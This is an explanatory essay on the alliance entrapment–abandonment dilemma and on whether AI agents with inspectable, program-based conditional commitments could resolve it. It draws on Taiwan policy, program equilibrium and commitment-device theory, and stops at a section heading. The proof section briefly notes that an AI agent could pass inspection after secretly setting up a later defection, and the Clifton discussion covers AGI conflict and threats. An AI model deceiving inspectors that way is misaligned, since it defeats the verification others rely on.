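# Whether machine-verifiable conditional commitments can end the tradeoff between entrapment and abandonment

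## The two fears of allies, and what a machine-verifiable commitment is

A military alliance is an agreement in which states promise to help one another in war. The promise is meant to keep rivals from attacking, but a state that counts on help may pick quarrels it would otherwise avoid. Political scientists have had settled terms for this problem since the 1980s. More recently, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether AI systems could bind themselves to promises that others can inspect line by line, as nobody can inspect a foreign minister's intentions. If they could, an ally might no longer have to choose between promising too much and promising too little.

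The problem has three parties: a defender, a protected ally that the defender promises to fight for, and a challenger that may attack the ally.

### Abandonment and entrapment

The protected ally fears abandonment, in which the defender does not fight when the ally needs help. The defender fears being drawn into an unwanted war that the ally provoked, which is called entrapment. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) based a theory of how allies behave on these two fears, though Snyder credited the concepts to a 1981 book by Michael Mandelbaum on nuclear weapons. According to David Rubin's *High, Dry and Allied* (2026), abandonment in Snyder's model also includes deserting an ally in peacetime, before anyone has threatened or attacked. A promise to fight mainly addresses abandonment in wartime.

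Steps that ease one fear usually worsen the other. A defender that worries about entrapment can keep its distance from the protected ally's quarrels and hint that help is not certain. The ally then has more reason to fear abandonment and may look for another partner. If the defender instead reassures its ally by backing it without conditions, the ally expects help whatever it does, and the defender is more likely to be drawn into a war it does not want.

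Snyder's explanation is that a defender deters a challenger by threatening to use force, but restrains an ally by threatening not to use it. A firm, explicit promise gives the defender leverage over the challenger, while a weak, ambiguous one gives it leverage over the ally, and the challenger and ally usually hear the same promise.

The defender would do best if the challenger felt sure that help would come and the ally did not. Snyder called an attempt to create both beliefs a straddle, and listed four aims that the defender has to balance: restraining the ally, not alienating it, deterring the challenger, and not provoking it. The defender can privately tell the ally that help is doubtful and the challenger that it is likely, but messages leak, so the two cannot differ much. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, tried something like a straddle before the First World War. He would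 not bind Britain to fight beside France against Germany in all circumstances, and he would not promise Germany that Britain would stay out. Snyder noted that historians disagreed on whether a clear stand in either direction could have averted the war.

The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether allies can find other partners. Snyder judged it more severe among several great powers, as in the decade before 1914, than between the two blocs of the Cold War. The stronger ally usually worries more about entrapment and the weaker one about abandonment, but Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, argue that a weaker ally can have both fears at once. In the late 1950s, Japan hosted American bases and feared being pulled into a conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union or China. South Korea had to manage both risks in the nuclear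 crises between the United States and North Korea. Assigning each ally one fear is therefore a simplification, though a workable one for a one-way promise.

### Moral hazard, and the problem's other names

Moral hazard connects the two fears. A protected ally takes more risks because the defender will share the losses, just as a driver with full insurance may take less care. If a promise did not change the ally's behaviour, the defender could promise firmly enough to deter the challenger and face no tradeoff. The standard example of moral hazard between allies is Germany's "blank cheque" to Austria-Hungary in 1914. *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) argues that this unconditional support weakened Austria-Hungary's motive to settle its long quarrel with Serbia politically.

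It is clearer how often governments fear that an emboldened ally will drag them into war than how often this happens. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have not identified any war in which the United States fought for an ally that an American commitment had emboldened. This is evidence against the more alarming accounts of entrapment, but American precautions may partly explain the record. RAND also found that Washington had allied with states it thought likely to entrap it, and had sought to limit the risk by putting conditions into those alliances.

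An emboldened ally is not always bad for the defender. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue in *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that the moral hazard alliances create can improve security. An ally with extra resources behind it is more willing to fight back, and a challenger who knows this may decide not to start a crisis. If this is right, a defender that removed all of its ally's boldness would lose some deterrence.

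Brett Benson records several names for the same problem in *Constructing International Security*. Snyder and Paul Diesing called it the deterrence-versus-restraint dilemma in 1977, Robert Jervis called it dual deterrence, and James Fearon wrote of moral hazard in alliances. A defender wants its promise to provide both deterrence and restraint, and the promise can go wrong through either abandonment or entrapment.

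### Three things called ambiguity

Defenders have often responded to the dilemma with ambiguity. "Ambiguity" can mean three different things here, and the differences start to matter once a program has to carry out the promise.

Vague wording leaves open what the promise covers or what it requires. The 1954 treaty between the United States and the Republic of China covered Taiwan, the Pescadores islands and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". The last phrase left unsettled whether the treaty covered several small islands just off the Chinese coast, and Benson reads that as deliberate. The North Atlantic Treaty specifies the occasion, an armed attack on a member in Europe or North America, but requires each of the other members only to take "such action as it deems necessary". A program can't execute a phrase like that until someone decides what it means.

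In a published lottery, by contrast, the defender states the exact probability that it will fight, and a random process outside its control decides whether it does. Benson suggests that a state could promise a 25 percent chance of intervening by making its help depend on whether two randomly chosen world leaders are both taller than a third. (The actual chance is one in three, because each of the three is equally likely to be the shortest, so the odds of even a simple lottery need checking.) Benson models ambiguous commitments as public probabilistic promises of this kind, whose terms can be clear even though their outcome is uncertain, and builds a theory of alliances on them.

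Ellsberg ambiguity is uncertainty to which the other parties can assign only a range of probabilities, not a single one. It is named after the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability can explain this preference, because red and black would both need to have less than an even chance in the second urn. A defender whose deliberations nobody can see is something like the second urn. The challenger and the protected ally may settle on different parts of the range, whereas a published lottery gives them both the same probability.

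Vague treaty wording can produce Ellsberg ambiguity, but not if everyone agrees on how the defender will read it. An AI agent whose program is open to inspection could run a published lottery fairly easily. Keeping others in Ellsberg ambiguity would be harder, because each inspection tends to narrow the range of probabilities they consider possible.

### The four parts of a machine-verifiable commitment

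A machine-verifiable conditional commitment is a rule of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" that a program carries out and others can check before they rely on it. Its use in running alliances is still hypothetical. Such a commitment has four parts: the rule, the trigger, the proof that the rule binds, and the execution.

The rule sets out what the defender will do in each case. Benson observes that military promises and threats already typically take this form, with a condition that triggers an obligation once somebody meets it. A program also requires the rule to cover each case in terms a machine can apply, including the cases in which the defender stays out. The rule may assign a stated probability of fighting to some cases.

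The trigger is the event that obliges the defender to fight under the rule, and it is the main safeguard against entrapment. If the rule obliges the defender to fight only after an unprovoked attack on the protected ally's territory, it does not cover a war the ally provoked, and the ally knows this in advance. The territory a trigger covers can decide whether an ally gets help. When Armenia fought Azerbaijan in 2020, the five other members of its alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization, gave it no military help. Rubin uses the episode as a test case for the ethics of failing an ally. Russia, the strongest member, held that the treaty covered Armenia's own territory and that the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh. An exact trigger would have settled in advance whether that region counted, but somebody would still have had to establish where the fighting was and who began it.

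The proof is evidence, available beforehand, that the rule governs what the defender will do. It addresses the fear of abandonment before any crisis and gives the challenger a reason to believe the threat. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how AI systems might supply such evidence. They might read one another's source code, as in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. Or they might rely on an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power that examines an agent and vouches for its intentions. Leskelä found serious weaknesses in both approaches. Current methods of building AI tend to produce systems that are opaque even to experts, and an agent that passes inspection may already have changed something in its surroundings that lets it defect later.

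Restraining an ally also depends on proof. The ally has to believe that its defender will stay out of a war the ally provokes, and defenders often have trouble convincing anyone of that. Zagare and Kilgour recount that during the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, German leaders felt they had to support Austria-Hungary because they feared it would otherwise tilt towards Britain and France. A defender in that position cannot credibly threaten to stay out, but it could if it were able to prove that its program would keep it out.

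The execution is the step from trigger to action, without a fresh decision by the defender. It addresses the fear of abandonment at the moment of attack, because the defender can renege only if it still has a choice. Leskelä's example is the automatic nuclear control system that the Soviet Union presumably built to ensure retaliation, which sensor readings alone could set off. Simple devices of this kind are comparatively easy for outsiders to understand, but they work badly when something happens that their builders did not foresee. Leskelä points to mistaken near-launches caused by such things as unusual weather. Without a fresh decision, the defender also loses a chance to notice that its promise no longer fits the situation.

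### A running example

A small set of invented payoffs makes the tradeoff easier to follow. These payoffs are not estimates for any real state, and different numbers would give different thresholds. Zagare and Kilgour used hypothetical payoffs similarly in a longer game. In their game, the challenger may make a demand, the protected ally may resist it, and the defender then chooses whether to support the ally. Probabilistic support was the defender's best policy unless the ally's threat to break off the relationship was highly credible. It sometimes both deterred the challenger and restrained the ally, but it always failed against a challenger that preferred fighting to backing down.

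In this example, a single number describes the defender: q, the probability that it fights in any war involving the protected ally, whoever started the war. The challenger and the ally both know q. Each gets 0 if it does not act, and acts only if it expects more than 0.

Let q be the probability that the defender fights. The challenger gains 3 from attacking if the defender stays out and loses 7 if the defender fights. Its expected gain is 3(1 − q) − 7q, or 3 − 10q, which is zero or less when q is at least 0.3. A cautious ally gains 4 from provoking a war if the defender helps and loses 6 if it does not. Its expected gain is 4q − 6(1 − q), or 10q − 6, which is zero or less when q is at most 0.6. A bold ally gains 8 with help and loses 2 without it. Its expected gain is 10q − 2, so it holds back only when q is at most 0.2.

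| Party and action | Defender fights | Defender stays out | Party holds back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger attacks | −7 | +3 | q is at least 0.3 |
| Cautious ally provokes a war | +4 | −6 | q is at most 0.6 |
| Bold ally provokes a war | +8 | −2 | q is at most 0.2 |

With a cautious ally, any q between 0.3 and 0.6 works, so a published lottery at 0.5 would work. The extremes fail in the two ways Snyder described. At q = 1 nobody attacks, but the cautious ally expects to gain 4 by provoking a war. At q = 0 the ally doesn't provoke a war, but the challenger expects to gain 3 by attacking. Between the extremes, each increase of 0.1 in q lowers the challenger's expected gain from attacking by 1 and raises the ally's expected gain from provoking a war by 1.

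With a bold ally, no single q can both restrain the ally and deter the challenger, because q is the same whether the ally was a victim or provoked the war. At 0.2, the highest value that restrains the ally, the challenger still expects to gain 1 by attacking. At 0.3, the lowest value that deters the challenger, the ally expects to gain 1 by provoking a war.

There are four positions on whether AI agents with verifiable rules would do better. The first is that they would, because a rule can make the defender likely to fight if its ally is attacked without provocation and unlikely to fight if the ally provoked the war. This would deter the challenger and restrain even a bold ally. The second is that commitments should stay ambiguous, because uncertainty can restrain both the challenger and the ally, while an exact promise may free one of them to act. The third is that a published threshold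 shows a challenger how far it can go without bringing the defender in. The fourth is that automatic rules, linked from one ally to the next, could turn a local war into a general one before anyone had decided to fight it.

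## The case that precise conditional commitments remove the tradeoff

In the running example, no single q works for a bold ally, because q applies to every war, whoever started it. A conditional promise can depend on who started the war, and the defender can make it openly. Leaks can't undermine it as they can Snyder's straddle, because the challenger and the ally read the same text, which gives each a reason to hold back. On this view, ambiguity has seemed necessary only because defenders made the same promise for wars the challenger starts and wars the ally starts.

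### Two promises over Taiwan

People have made this argument most directly about Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Turpin's *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* (2026) describes strategic ambiguity as the American policy of not saying publicly whether the United States would intervene if China attacked. Turpin wants Washington to reconsider the policy now that a fragile partnership with China has become a hostile rivalry. Defenders of the policy value it for dual deterrence, meaning that China has to consider that the United States might help Taiwan, and Taiwan can't count on that help if it brings on a war by declaring independence.

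In the 2020 debate over defending Taiwan, both camps tended to assume that only ambiguity could deter both Beijing and Taipei. Richard Haass and David Sacks, who wanted an unequivocal promise to defend the island, therefore stressed that deterring a declaration of independence was no longer a primary concern. *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* (2020), published in The Strategist, rejected the assumption that only ambiguity could deter both. The National Interest reprinted the article that month as *Strategic Clarity vs Dual Deterrence on Taiwan is a False Dichotomy* (Cotton, 2020).

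Cotton proposed two clear public guarantees. The United States would help Taiwan after an unprovoked attack, and it would not help if Taiwan provoked the conflict by declaring independence. China would then face a firmer threat than it does under ambiguity, and Taiwan would have at least as much reason as before to avoid provoking China.

Cotton accepted that ambiguity sometimes deters better than a clear line, because an adversary may feel free to do anything short of crossing the line. He cited Dean Acheson's speech of January 1950, which left South Korea outside an American "defensive perimeter" and is blamed by some people for encouraging North Korea to invade. He thought Taiwan was different. China was already using every means short of force, and nobody would believe a threat to answer diplomatic or economic pressure with American force, which would be grossly disproportionate and illegal.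 Ambiguity about the response to such pressure therefore gained Washington little. Ambiguity about an invasion might even do harm, because China could conclude that Washington was leaving itself a way out.

The promise not to help is the weaker half of the proposal, and Cotton's article in The Strategist raises two objections to it. China might conclude that Washington cared less about Taiwan than it had seemed to, since keeping Taiwan out of Chinese hands would still have advantages after a declaration of independence. China might also interfere in Taiwanese politics to bring about a declaration and so remove American protection. Cotton's fallback was to guarantee help after an unprovoked attack and stay ambiguous about a war that followed a declaration. A later opinion article in Taiwan News proposed a "dual clarity" in which Washington would oppose any unilateral declaration of independence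 and respond decisively to force. Opposing a declaration is softer than promising not to help, because Washington could oppose it and still fight in the war that followed.

### The running example with two probabilities

In the running example, Cotton's proposal replaces q with two probabilities. The defender fights with probability p after an unprovoked attack and with probability f after its ally has provoked a war. The challenger considers only p when deciding whether to attack, and the ally considers only f when deciding whether to provoke a war. The earlier thresholds still apply, so the challenger holds back when p is at least 0.3, a bold ally holds back when f is at most 0.2, and a cautious ally holds back when f is at most 0.6.

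| Defender's rule | Challenger's expected gain from attacking | Bold ally's expected gain from provoking a war |
|---|---|---|
| Always fight (p = f = 1) | −7 | +8 |
| Never fight (p = f = 0) | +3 | −2 |
| One lottery for every war (p = f = 0.25) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fight only after an unprovoked attack (p = 1, f = 0) | −7 | −2 |

The tradeoff came from forcing p and f to be equal, as any promise with a single probability does. With a bold ally, a rule works only if p is between 0.3 and 1 and f is between 0 and 0.2, so the two can't be equal. At p = 1 and f = 0, both parties expect a clear loss from acting, so the rule would still work if the defender had slightly misjudged their payoffs.

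The same numbers show when an engineered declaration would be a problem. Suppose the challenger can manoeuvre the ally into provoking a war, and the challenger's payoffs from that war are unchanged. The challenger expects 3 − 10f from doing so, so it is deterred only if f is at least 0.3. With a cautious ally, any f between 0.3 and 0.6 still restrains both the challenger and the ally, which gives some support to Cotton's fallback. With a bold ally, the old conflict returns, but only for wars that the ally provokes.

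This works only if the challenger and the ally believe the two numbers, and a government can have reasons to break either promise later. After an attack it may prefer to avoid the war, and after a provocation it may stand by its ally for fear of losing it, as Germany did in 1908–09. Research on programs that can read one another suggests how a defender might bind itself to both promises.

### Program equilibrium and commitment devices

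*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's idea, introduced in the 1940s, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and data. One program can therefore read another and compare it with itself.

Tennenholtz applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs in Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player always gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 2.

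In Tennenholtz's version, the players submit programs that choose for them. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by being the only one to change programs, and Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium. Each program checks the other's text, not its decision, so neither has to wait for the other to decide first.

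The idea extends to any number of players. Tennenholtz's general program contains a separate punishment for each possible deviator. If player 3's text differs from the agreed one, all the others use whichever strategies hold player 3's payoff lowest, assuming that player 3 responds as well as it can. For a player i, this floor is

v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff).

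Tennenholtz proved that program equilibrium can produce all payoffs that are feasible and individually rational, and no others. Payoffs are feasible if some set of independently chosen strategies would produce them, and individually rational if no player gets less than its floor. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a similar result about games that the same players repeat many times.

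But conditional promises can contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. They avoid this problem with commitment devices that respond to the other player's choice of device, not to the action that device produces, so every pair of devices leads to exactly one pair of actions.

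Their main theorem states that every finite two-person game has a complete, voluntary space of commitment devices. "Complete" means that for every individually rational correlated strategy, the game of choosing devices has a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs, though the players may have to choose their devices at random. A correlated strategy is a probability distribution over pairs of actions, so it can include a joint coin toss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. "Voluntary" means that either player can decline to commit and take any ordinary action, and that the other player's device can't depend on which action that player takes.

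Joint randomness matters when one side has to give way. In one game from Kalai and colleagues, each player gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so without commitment devices they get 2 each. With the devices, they can toss a coin to decide who gives way, which gives each an expected payoff of 5. Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, and in a variant of this game Kalai and colleagues put the best equal payoff from such programs at 3⅛ each.

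The players can run the lottery without a referee. Each device contains a description of the agreed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole-number part, and use the remainder to draw the outcome. As long as one player picks its number uniformly at random, the other can't bias the draw. If the descriptions differ, both devices take their fallback actions, which in equilibrium serve as punishments. A defender could run a published lottery this way, with the ally or the challenger supplying one of the two sealed numbers, so nobody would have to trust the defender to draw fairly.

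Some promises depend on what others actually do. Two defenders might each promise to fight if the other fights. Both fighting and both staying out would then be consistent with their promises. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) say that players disagree when their promises fit no outcome, or fit several but none that is best for everyone. They assume that a disagreement gives every player the worst payoff in the game. With this assumption, they prove a folk theorem for two players. With four or more players, every combination of actions becomes an equilibrium, because players can make promises under which any lone deviation ends in disagreement. That result is too permissive to guide an alliance, and they turn to a stricter test that also rules out deviations by groups.

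### Recognising a partner without identical code

Comparing program texts is a fragile way to recognise a partner. Critch points out that adding a stray comment to one copy of Tennenholtz's program, or translating it into another programming language, would make the other copy defect against it. Two allies that hired different contractors to program the same pact could therefore end up with programs that defect against each other.

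Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system is sound, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, without giving hints, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

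The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. The system can verify this argument from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates too. This works even if different people wrote the FairBots in different languages.

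FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. PrudentBot, a second program from Barasz and colleagues, defects against such a program but cooperates with itself and with FairBot. An ally that reasoned like PrudentBot would exploit an unconditional promise of help, but could still cooperate with a defender whose help had conditions. Barasz and colleagues worked mainly with proofs of unlimited length. Critch showed that such cooperation survives when programs can search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is large enough.

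Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Running the network to see what it does may still be possible. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, introduced a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every step has probability ε of ending the chain. If ε is 0.05, a chain contains 19 simulations on average.

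With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts two simulations, each of which may start two more, and for small ε the number can grow without end. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but then it may not detect which player defected first.

Cooper and colleagues construct a three-player game in which player 1 needs to know who defected first. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. Player 2 or player 3 can raise its own payoff to 11 by defecting alone. Suppose player 2 defects and player 3 defects in reply. If player 1 correctly punishes player 2, player 2 ends with 5, less than it would have got by cooperating. If player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake, player 2 still gets 11. A player 1 that simulates only player 2 and sees it defect can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was responding to player 3. A defender has a similar problem when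 it has to decide whether its ally provoked the war or was a victim.

Their solution uses a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to place itself at a step in an imaginary repeated game, then simulates all the programs at every earlier step to recover a history that shows who defected first. These programs can sustain any feasible payoffs, including those reached through joint lotteries, that leave every player strictly above its floor. The expected running time is manageable if the programs store results they have already computed, but can be infinite otherwise.

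Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who would get 10 gold pieces each by cooperating. A pirate who cheats can get 14, and the others can hold him to 9 only if both of them hire a lawyer. If he cheats at random three-quarters of the time, the other two pirates' programs detect this separately and often fail to react together. He can then expect at least 10 21/32, which is more than he would get by cooperating. The full result does hold when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. Deterrence doesn't work that way, because the defender's readiness to fight harms the challenger only if the challenger attacks. A defence pact that relied on simulation might therefore need a public source of random numbers.

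### A three-party pact, traced through two wars

The program below adapts Tennenholtz's separate punishments to the running example. The defender, the protected ally and the challenger all submit the same text.

```
PACT
Inputs: ROLE, the other two programs, ORIGIN of any war

if ROLE = challenger:
    do not attack
if ROLE = ally:
    do not provoke a war
    if the defender's program is not PACT, look for another defender
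if ROLE = defender:
    if ORIGIN = no war:               stay at peace
    if ORIGIN = challenger attacked:  fight with probability 1     (p)
    if ORIGIN = ally provoked:        fight with probability 0     (f)
    if ORIGIN = unclear:              fight with probability 0.5   (q)
```

The first case is an unprovoked war, in which the challenger swaps PACT for a program that attacks while the other two keep PACT. ORIGIN becomes "challenger attacked", the defender fights with certainty, and the challenger gets −7 instead of the 0 it would have had under PACT. The challenger can work this out beforehand by reading the defender's program, so it has no reason to make the swap.

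If a bold ally replaces PACT with a program that provokes a war, ORIGIN becomes "ally provoked", the defender stays out, and the ally gets −2 instead of 0. Under a blank cheque, the ally would have got 8 from the same provocation.

The defender also gains nothing by submitting a program that never fights. The challenger is still running PACT and doesn't attack, so the defender has no war to avoid, and its ally starts looking for protection elsewhere. If losing the ally would leave the defender at all worse off, it does better by keeping PACT. No party gains by dropping PACT alone, so the three copies form a program equilibrium. Nobody fights in it, and the defender loses nothing by promising to fight with certainty as long as the promise deters an attack. The definition doesn't cover two parties dropping PACT together, such as a defender that abandons the pact and a challenger that then attacks.

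Tennenholtz's program would punish the challenger as soon as the challenger's program text differed, which in a defence pact could mean starting a war over wording alone. PACT instead waits for the challenger to act. It therefore needs an input, ORIGIN, that Tennenholtz's proof lacks, and a line of code for wars whose origin nobody can establish. In those wars the defender again has only a single q, and a q of 0.5 restrains a cautious ally but not a bold one.

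### Private information, and why AI systems might do better than states

Parties that can bind themselves may still fight because one of them doesn't know how strong the other is. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which country 1 proposes a division of disputed territory and country 2 goes to war if it refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, a country 2 that has one refuses the proposal and goes to war.

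Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but it won't while it has to guess, because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though country 2 could have proved that it was strong.

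DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that discloses information only to a party whose own device matches the agreed one. The agreed device also fixes what each party will do with the information, so country 1 would learn the weak point only after binding itself not to attack it. A party that submits a different device also faces punishment.

In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that the payoffs available in equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. The second condition means that each player, knowing its own private information but not the others', expects at least as much as it could get under the harshest punishment the others can commit to. The set includes every efficient outcome, meaning any outcome where one player can't do better without another doing worse. An earlier theorem by Forges assumed that players couldn't prove their private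 information, so it covered only outcomes that gave nobody a reason to lie. A defender could use conditional disclosure to show a challenger that it has the forces to keep its promise without exposing where they are vulnerable. The model requires disclosures that nobody can fake and a random signal that everyone trusts, abilities they called "inaccessible to current systems".

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives reasons to expect that later systems could have these abilities. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. An AGI could copy itself and let a rival examine the copy until satisfied about its commitments. Two AGIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other and send back only the facts needed for a bargain. They could also jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Governments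 can't copy their officials for a rival to question, and a legislature can't make its successors unable to repeal a treaty.

Clifton doesn't predict that such systems will avoid war, because AGIs may become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves or understand a rival's inner workings. A system whose rivals are gaining on it may not have time to build a more transparent successor. In very complex systems, the willingness to fight may depend on so many things that only a simulation that takes a lot of computation could reveal it. Clifton also warns that partial progress could make matters worse, because more credible commitments could lead actors to make threats more often. The optimistic case is therefore stronger for mature systems that can already inspect one another than for systems that are still learning to do so.

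### The assumptions behind the proofs

The theorems assume that the players see the true code. Tennenholtz's computer runs the same programs that it compares, but an inspector at a foreign ministry would need proof that the code on display is the code that will actually run. Theorists have disagreed about how much a commitment can achieve when others can't observe it. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Katz and Shapiro that handing a decision to an unobserved agent can't really change a game's equilibrium. They also cite a 1993 result by Fershtman and Kalai that such delegation can change the payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

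PACT also assumes that all three parties observe the trigger and classify it the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deviation is a difference between two files, which a computer can detect without error. An error about who provoked whom would make the defender apply f to a victim or p to a provoker.

The players also have to settle on compatible programs. The folk theorems show that many outcomes can be equilibria, but they don't select one. In the running example, every p from 0.3 to 1 works with every f from 0 to 0.2, so a defender and a bold ally could agree on the principle and still submit programs with different texts. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office that stocks many contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that the parties would usually settle on a contract by talking beforehand. A defender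 and its ally can talk years in advance, but the challenger would have to take part too, and it may already have made an incompatible commitment.

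## The case for keeping commitments ambiguous

PACT has to fall back on a single q when nobody can establish who started a war. That often happens when a war grows out of border skirmishes, because each side blames the other. Governments that expected such wars have sometimes promised help without saying whether they would fight, and some theorists think they were right to do so.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that any loophole a challenger can see weakens the threat against it. In a 1997 model by James Fearon, a partial commitment deters nobody because the challenger takes it as a sign that the defender will stay out. Yet Fearon noticed that governments keep making such commitments. Benson explains this by noting that both theories leave out the moral hazard of the protected ally. A defender willing to fight may still make an ambiguous promise to restrain its ally, so a challenger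 that knows this cannot infer a lack of resolve from the ambiguity.

### Quemoy and "deterrence by uncertainty"

In 1954 Mao Zedong, the leader of Communist China, called for Taiwan to be "liberated", and his forces began shelling Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese coast. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government held both islands. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to deter further attacks, especially on Taiwan. By Schelling's reasoning, he should have promised to defend everything the Nationalists held, but his treaty with them that year left the defense of Quemoy to a later "mutual agreement". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called this "deterrence by uncertainty" and said the treaty would not let the Nationalists involve the United States in a war with Communist China.

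Benson argues that Washington promised less for Quemoy because Chiang could have exploited a firm promise there more easily. The offshore islands were scattered along a long coastline, and skirmishes included attacks both from the islands and on them, so an outsider would have struggled to tell who had started a particular fight. With a firm guarantee, Chiang could have provoked the Communists and then called for American help. A guarantee of Taiwan itself gave him less opportunity to do this.

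Washington also tried something like Snyder's straddle. It insisted on exchanging secret notes with the Nationalists, which made clear that the United States would decide for itself whether to help them, while Eisenhower and Dulles boasted that they wouldn't hesitate to use nuclear weapons against Communist China. Benson doubts that contradictory messages can work for long, because the ally and the challenger both understand the defender's problem and can discount what it tells them. His theory therefore relies on one public promise that both can read.

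Quemoy is better evidence of why a government might choose ambiguity than of whether ambiguity works. The Communists didn't take Taiwan, but they might not have taken it under a firm promise either. The same islands were also at the centre of another crisis in 1958.

### Benson's theory of commitment design

American policy towards Taiwan inspired Benson to write *Constructing International Security*. Its central model appears in Benson (2012), in *A Theory of Commitment Design*, and starts from a standard account of war as failed bargaining. Two states want the same territory or policy, and they fight if they can't agree on how to divide it. Benson adds a defender, and the moves come in this order:

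1. The defender chooses its commitment to the ally. It can promise nothing, promise help in every case, attach conditions, or promise to help with some probability.
2. The challenger and the ally bargain, knowing what the defender has promised.
3. If the bargaining fails, they go to war, and the defender decides how much assistance to send.

In Benson's simplest version, only the challenger can start the dispute, and the defender observes everything that leads to war. A second version lets either side start the dispute, so the defender's promise can depend on which side started it. Benson also considers what changes when the defender can't observe the actions that led to war.

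Neither side will accept a settlement worth less to it than fighting. In the running example, a firm promise raises the bold ally's expected gain from war, and so the least it will accept, by 10, and lowers the challenger's by the same amount. A probabilistic promise shifts both amounts by less, which restrains the ally. Benson argues that it also produces settlements the defender prefers, because parties unsure whether the defender will help have reason to make moderate demands.

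A defender might instead promise certain but limited help. In 1656, for example, Brandenburg pledged 2,400 men and 600 horses to France, which pledged 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return. Benson thinks such limits are often not credible, because a defender that has joined a war has strong reasons to win it. A verifiable program might enforce a limit that a government would abandon, which would weaken this argument for using probabilities. But a limit that applied to every war would have the same defect as a single q, since it would help provokers and victims equally.

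In Benson's theory, which promise suits a defender depends on its power relative to the other two parties, how much it values the ally's security, how it would like the dispute to end, and whether it can observe the hostile acts that lead to war. A defender that wants the same settlement as its ally has little reason to worry about emboldening it. The danger is greater for a powerful defender, because an ally that expects the defender's help to make a large difference has more reason to take risks.

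A conditional promise, such as the one with p = 1 and f = 0, is of little use unless the defender can see who started a war. In *Errata*, a list of corrections to the book, Benson (2013) gives the full hypothesis that when actions are unobservable, both probabilistic and unconditional commitments are more likely than conditional ones. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a defender should always be ambiguous when it can't see who started a war.

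In the running example, a lottery is enough for a cautious ally, but with a bold one the defender has to decide which war it fears more. If it mainly fears an attack by the challenger, it may prefer to promise help in every case and put up with an ally that makes trouble.

### What the treaty record shows

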